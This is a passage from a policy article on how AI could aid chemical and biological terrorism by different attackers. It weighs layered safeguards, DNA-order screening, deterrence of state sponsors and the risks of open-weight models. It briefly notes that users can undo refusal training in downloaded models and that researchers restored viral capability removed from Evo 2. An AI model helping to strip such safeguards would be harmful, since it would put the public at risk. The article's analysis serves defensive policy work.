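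Dividing attackers into novices and experts also leaves out the people in between. Chan and colleagues think someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions. Scientists in neighboring fields could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists would mainly use it to work faster and cover more ground, though it could also help them when their work goes wrong. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas.

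People with some training may be the most important attackers to plan for, because they are much more common than weapons experts and more capable than beginners. Anthropic's lower threshold includes them, since it gives undergraduate science degrees as an example of a basic technical background. Its filters and tests therefore have to cover biology graduates as well as people who have never used a laboratory.

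### Attackers without a sponsor

When a group has no state sponsor, other governments have no sponsor to threaten to deter an attack. They may also get less warning, because their intelligence agencies can't discover the plot by watching a hostile government for signs that it is helping the group. Protection then depends more on making the attack fail or limiting the damage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups safeguards into four layers, as Zhang explains. Developers can provide the first three by training a model not to help with dangerous work, controlling how people use it and monitoring it after release. The fourth is society's ability to withstand an attack. No single safeguard has proved sufficient, so the usual advice is to combine them in case one catches what another misses.

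How much each layer helps depends on the attacker. Filters do the most to stop people who could not proceed without the model's help, and less to stop a trained scientist. According to Chan and colleagues, insiders are a separate problem because they can get past checks on identity and authorization. Anthropic's plan to reserve its most advanced biological help for verified scientists would keep out most novices and armed groups. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, the plan might have let in an attacker, because he had a real job at a real institution. Stopping someone like him depends more on how well a laboratory supervises its staff and controls its materials.

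Screening purchases can work even when a model's safeguards fail, because AI can't supply materials. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point, where a design on a computer becomes a physical object. They also warn that AI design tools are straining the screening of DNA orders. In October 2024 Britain recommended that DNA suppliers check both customers and orders. The guidance is voluntary, EconoTimes reports, though the government says it could make it mandatory. If a group has no sponsor to supply its materials, the case for mandatory checks is strong, because a few suppliers that don't check could make the other suppliers' checks ineffective.

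Police have a better chance of noticing a group when it buys things, recruits people or tests what it has made. They don't need to understand its weapons to disrupt it, as the arrests of Aum's leaders over a land deal showed. They would have fewer such chances to notice a single person using an open-weight model. For biological attacks, the last defense is public health, including early detection, vaccines and hospitals with room for more patients. These make an attack less severe, whoever carries it out, and also help in a natural outbreak. They are less useful against a nerve agent, which can kill before most of the health system has time to respond.

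### When a state is still involved

If AI mainly strengthens groups that already have state sponsors, deterrence can still work because there is a government to punish. McCallum said that Russia and Iran were using criminals to carry out hostile acts in Britain, which both governments deny. Police had made more than 50 arrests over operations connected to Iran, and he said Iran was showing interest in harder targets, such as military sites.

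Pressure can also weaken a sponsor without making it stop. Reuters quotes McCallum as saying that 1,000 Russian officials have been expelled from embassies since the invasion of Ukraine. He says the expulsions reduced Russia's capabilities and left it dependent on volunteers and paid criminals. AI might partly make up for the loss by giving those recruits instructions a trained officer would once have given in person. McCallum doesn't seem to have said that this has happened. Even if it did, Russia would still be choosing and paying the recruits, so Britain could still hold it responsible.

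Export controls also remain useful against sponsored groups. Most of the components investigators found in the Houthis' missiles came from countries other than Iran. A group with better design advice from AI would still need those parts, and governments could try to stop their sale or intercept them. The same controls could hinder a group with no sponsor, which would have to get the parts without a state's money and smuggling networks.

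The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from making, keeping, using or transferring biological weapons. It affects armed groups only through the governments that might arm or police them. A United Nations working group on strengthening the convention will meet in Geneva from December 7 to 11, 2026, EconoTimes reports. A stronger treaty would help most against a government deliberately giving weapons to an armed group, the danger that deterrence already addresses best.

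Governments also have to divide their resources between the two kinds of attacker. According to CNN, McCallum said that MI5 now does about as much work on hostile states as on terrorism, and that its caseload on states had quadrupled in ten years. He said MI5 was devoting more resources to state threats than it did during the Cold War. Such an agency could reasonably give most of its attention to sponsored plots, which are more common, and still miss an independent group trying to kill far more people.

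### Open-weight models

When a developer lets people download a model, two of the four layers of protection, usage controls and monitoring, largely disappear. Training the model to refuse also becomes less reliable, because users can modify their own copies. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out data on viruses that infect people, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored some of the missing ability.

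Open-weight models have lagged behind the best closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at six months to a year. Filters on a closed model may therefore keep an ability from the public for only months.

Neither of the newer estimates measures help with biology, where the gap between open-weight and closed models could be larger or smaller. In August 2025, an open-weight model that OpenAI tested before release scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about laboratory problems and practical know-how. Active Site published its results about eight months after its trial began, so open-weight models could match the models used in such a trial before its results come out.

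The delay is still useful because tests of the best closed models give governments an early idea of what anyone may soon be able to download. Governments can use the time to improve screening or prepare hospitals, but they would have to act on written tests and other early evidence.

Releasing models openly lets more researchers study them, makes people less reliant on a few companies, and lets defenders use the models to find weaknesses. Zhang doubts that defenders will benefit enough in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one success and defenders have to protect everything. The benefits are easier to see in medicine, because the tools that could help someone design a dangerous agent can also help design a vaccine.

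Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognized that limiting the release of the most capable open-weight models is one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear process for imposing such limits. In 2024, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and his co-authors called for the US government to review the most concerning biological models before release. Reviewing an open-weight model after release would be too late, because it could no longer be withdrawn.

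One country's review would cover only part of the problem. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major Chinese developers of open-weight models, have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they plan for. Many specialized tools are also public. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Open-weight models matter most to groups without sponsors, because a state could run its own models for a group it supported.

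### Is it a mistake to plan for the worst?

Glazzard and colleagues warned that planning for mass-casualty attacks diverts money and attention. Such planning can also burden people who mean no harm, including scientists when a filter blocks their legitimate work.

Worst-case planning is also hard to stop. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If so, no test result would justify ending the precautions, and officials could keep adding to them as long as someone could imagine a worse attack.

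The usual reply is that a very unlikely attack can still matter if it would kill enough people. A one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people would mean an average of 1,000 deaths a year, far more than the roughly 16 a year in START's record of CBRN attacks since 1990. If the chance were one in 100,000, the average would be ten, which is below the rate in that record. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to know which figure is closer, so the calculation can't be used to decide how much to spend.

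Preparing for an attack is easier to justify when the measure would be worthwhile even if the fear of an attack were exaggerated. Better detection of outbreaks would save lives even if terrorists never attacked, and mandatory screening of DNA orders would help against novices, trained scientists and sponsored groups. Measures that are costly or hard to reverse need much better evidence about a particular attacker, which the Bush administration lacked when it invaded Iraq.

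Restrictions on open-weight models are harder to judge. One reason to be cautious before release is that a developer can't recall a model that proves dangerous, whereas a government can later lift an unnecessary restriction. But a restriction would deprive researchers of useful tools, and it would achieve little if a similar model were already available from another country. A government considering one should therefore ask how much capability the new model adds to what people can already download, and which attackers could use that added capability.
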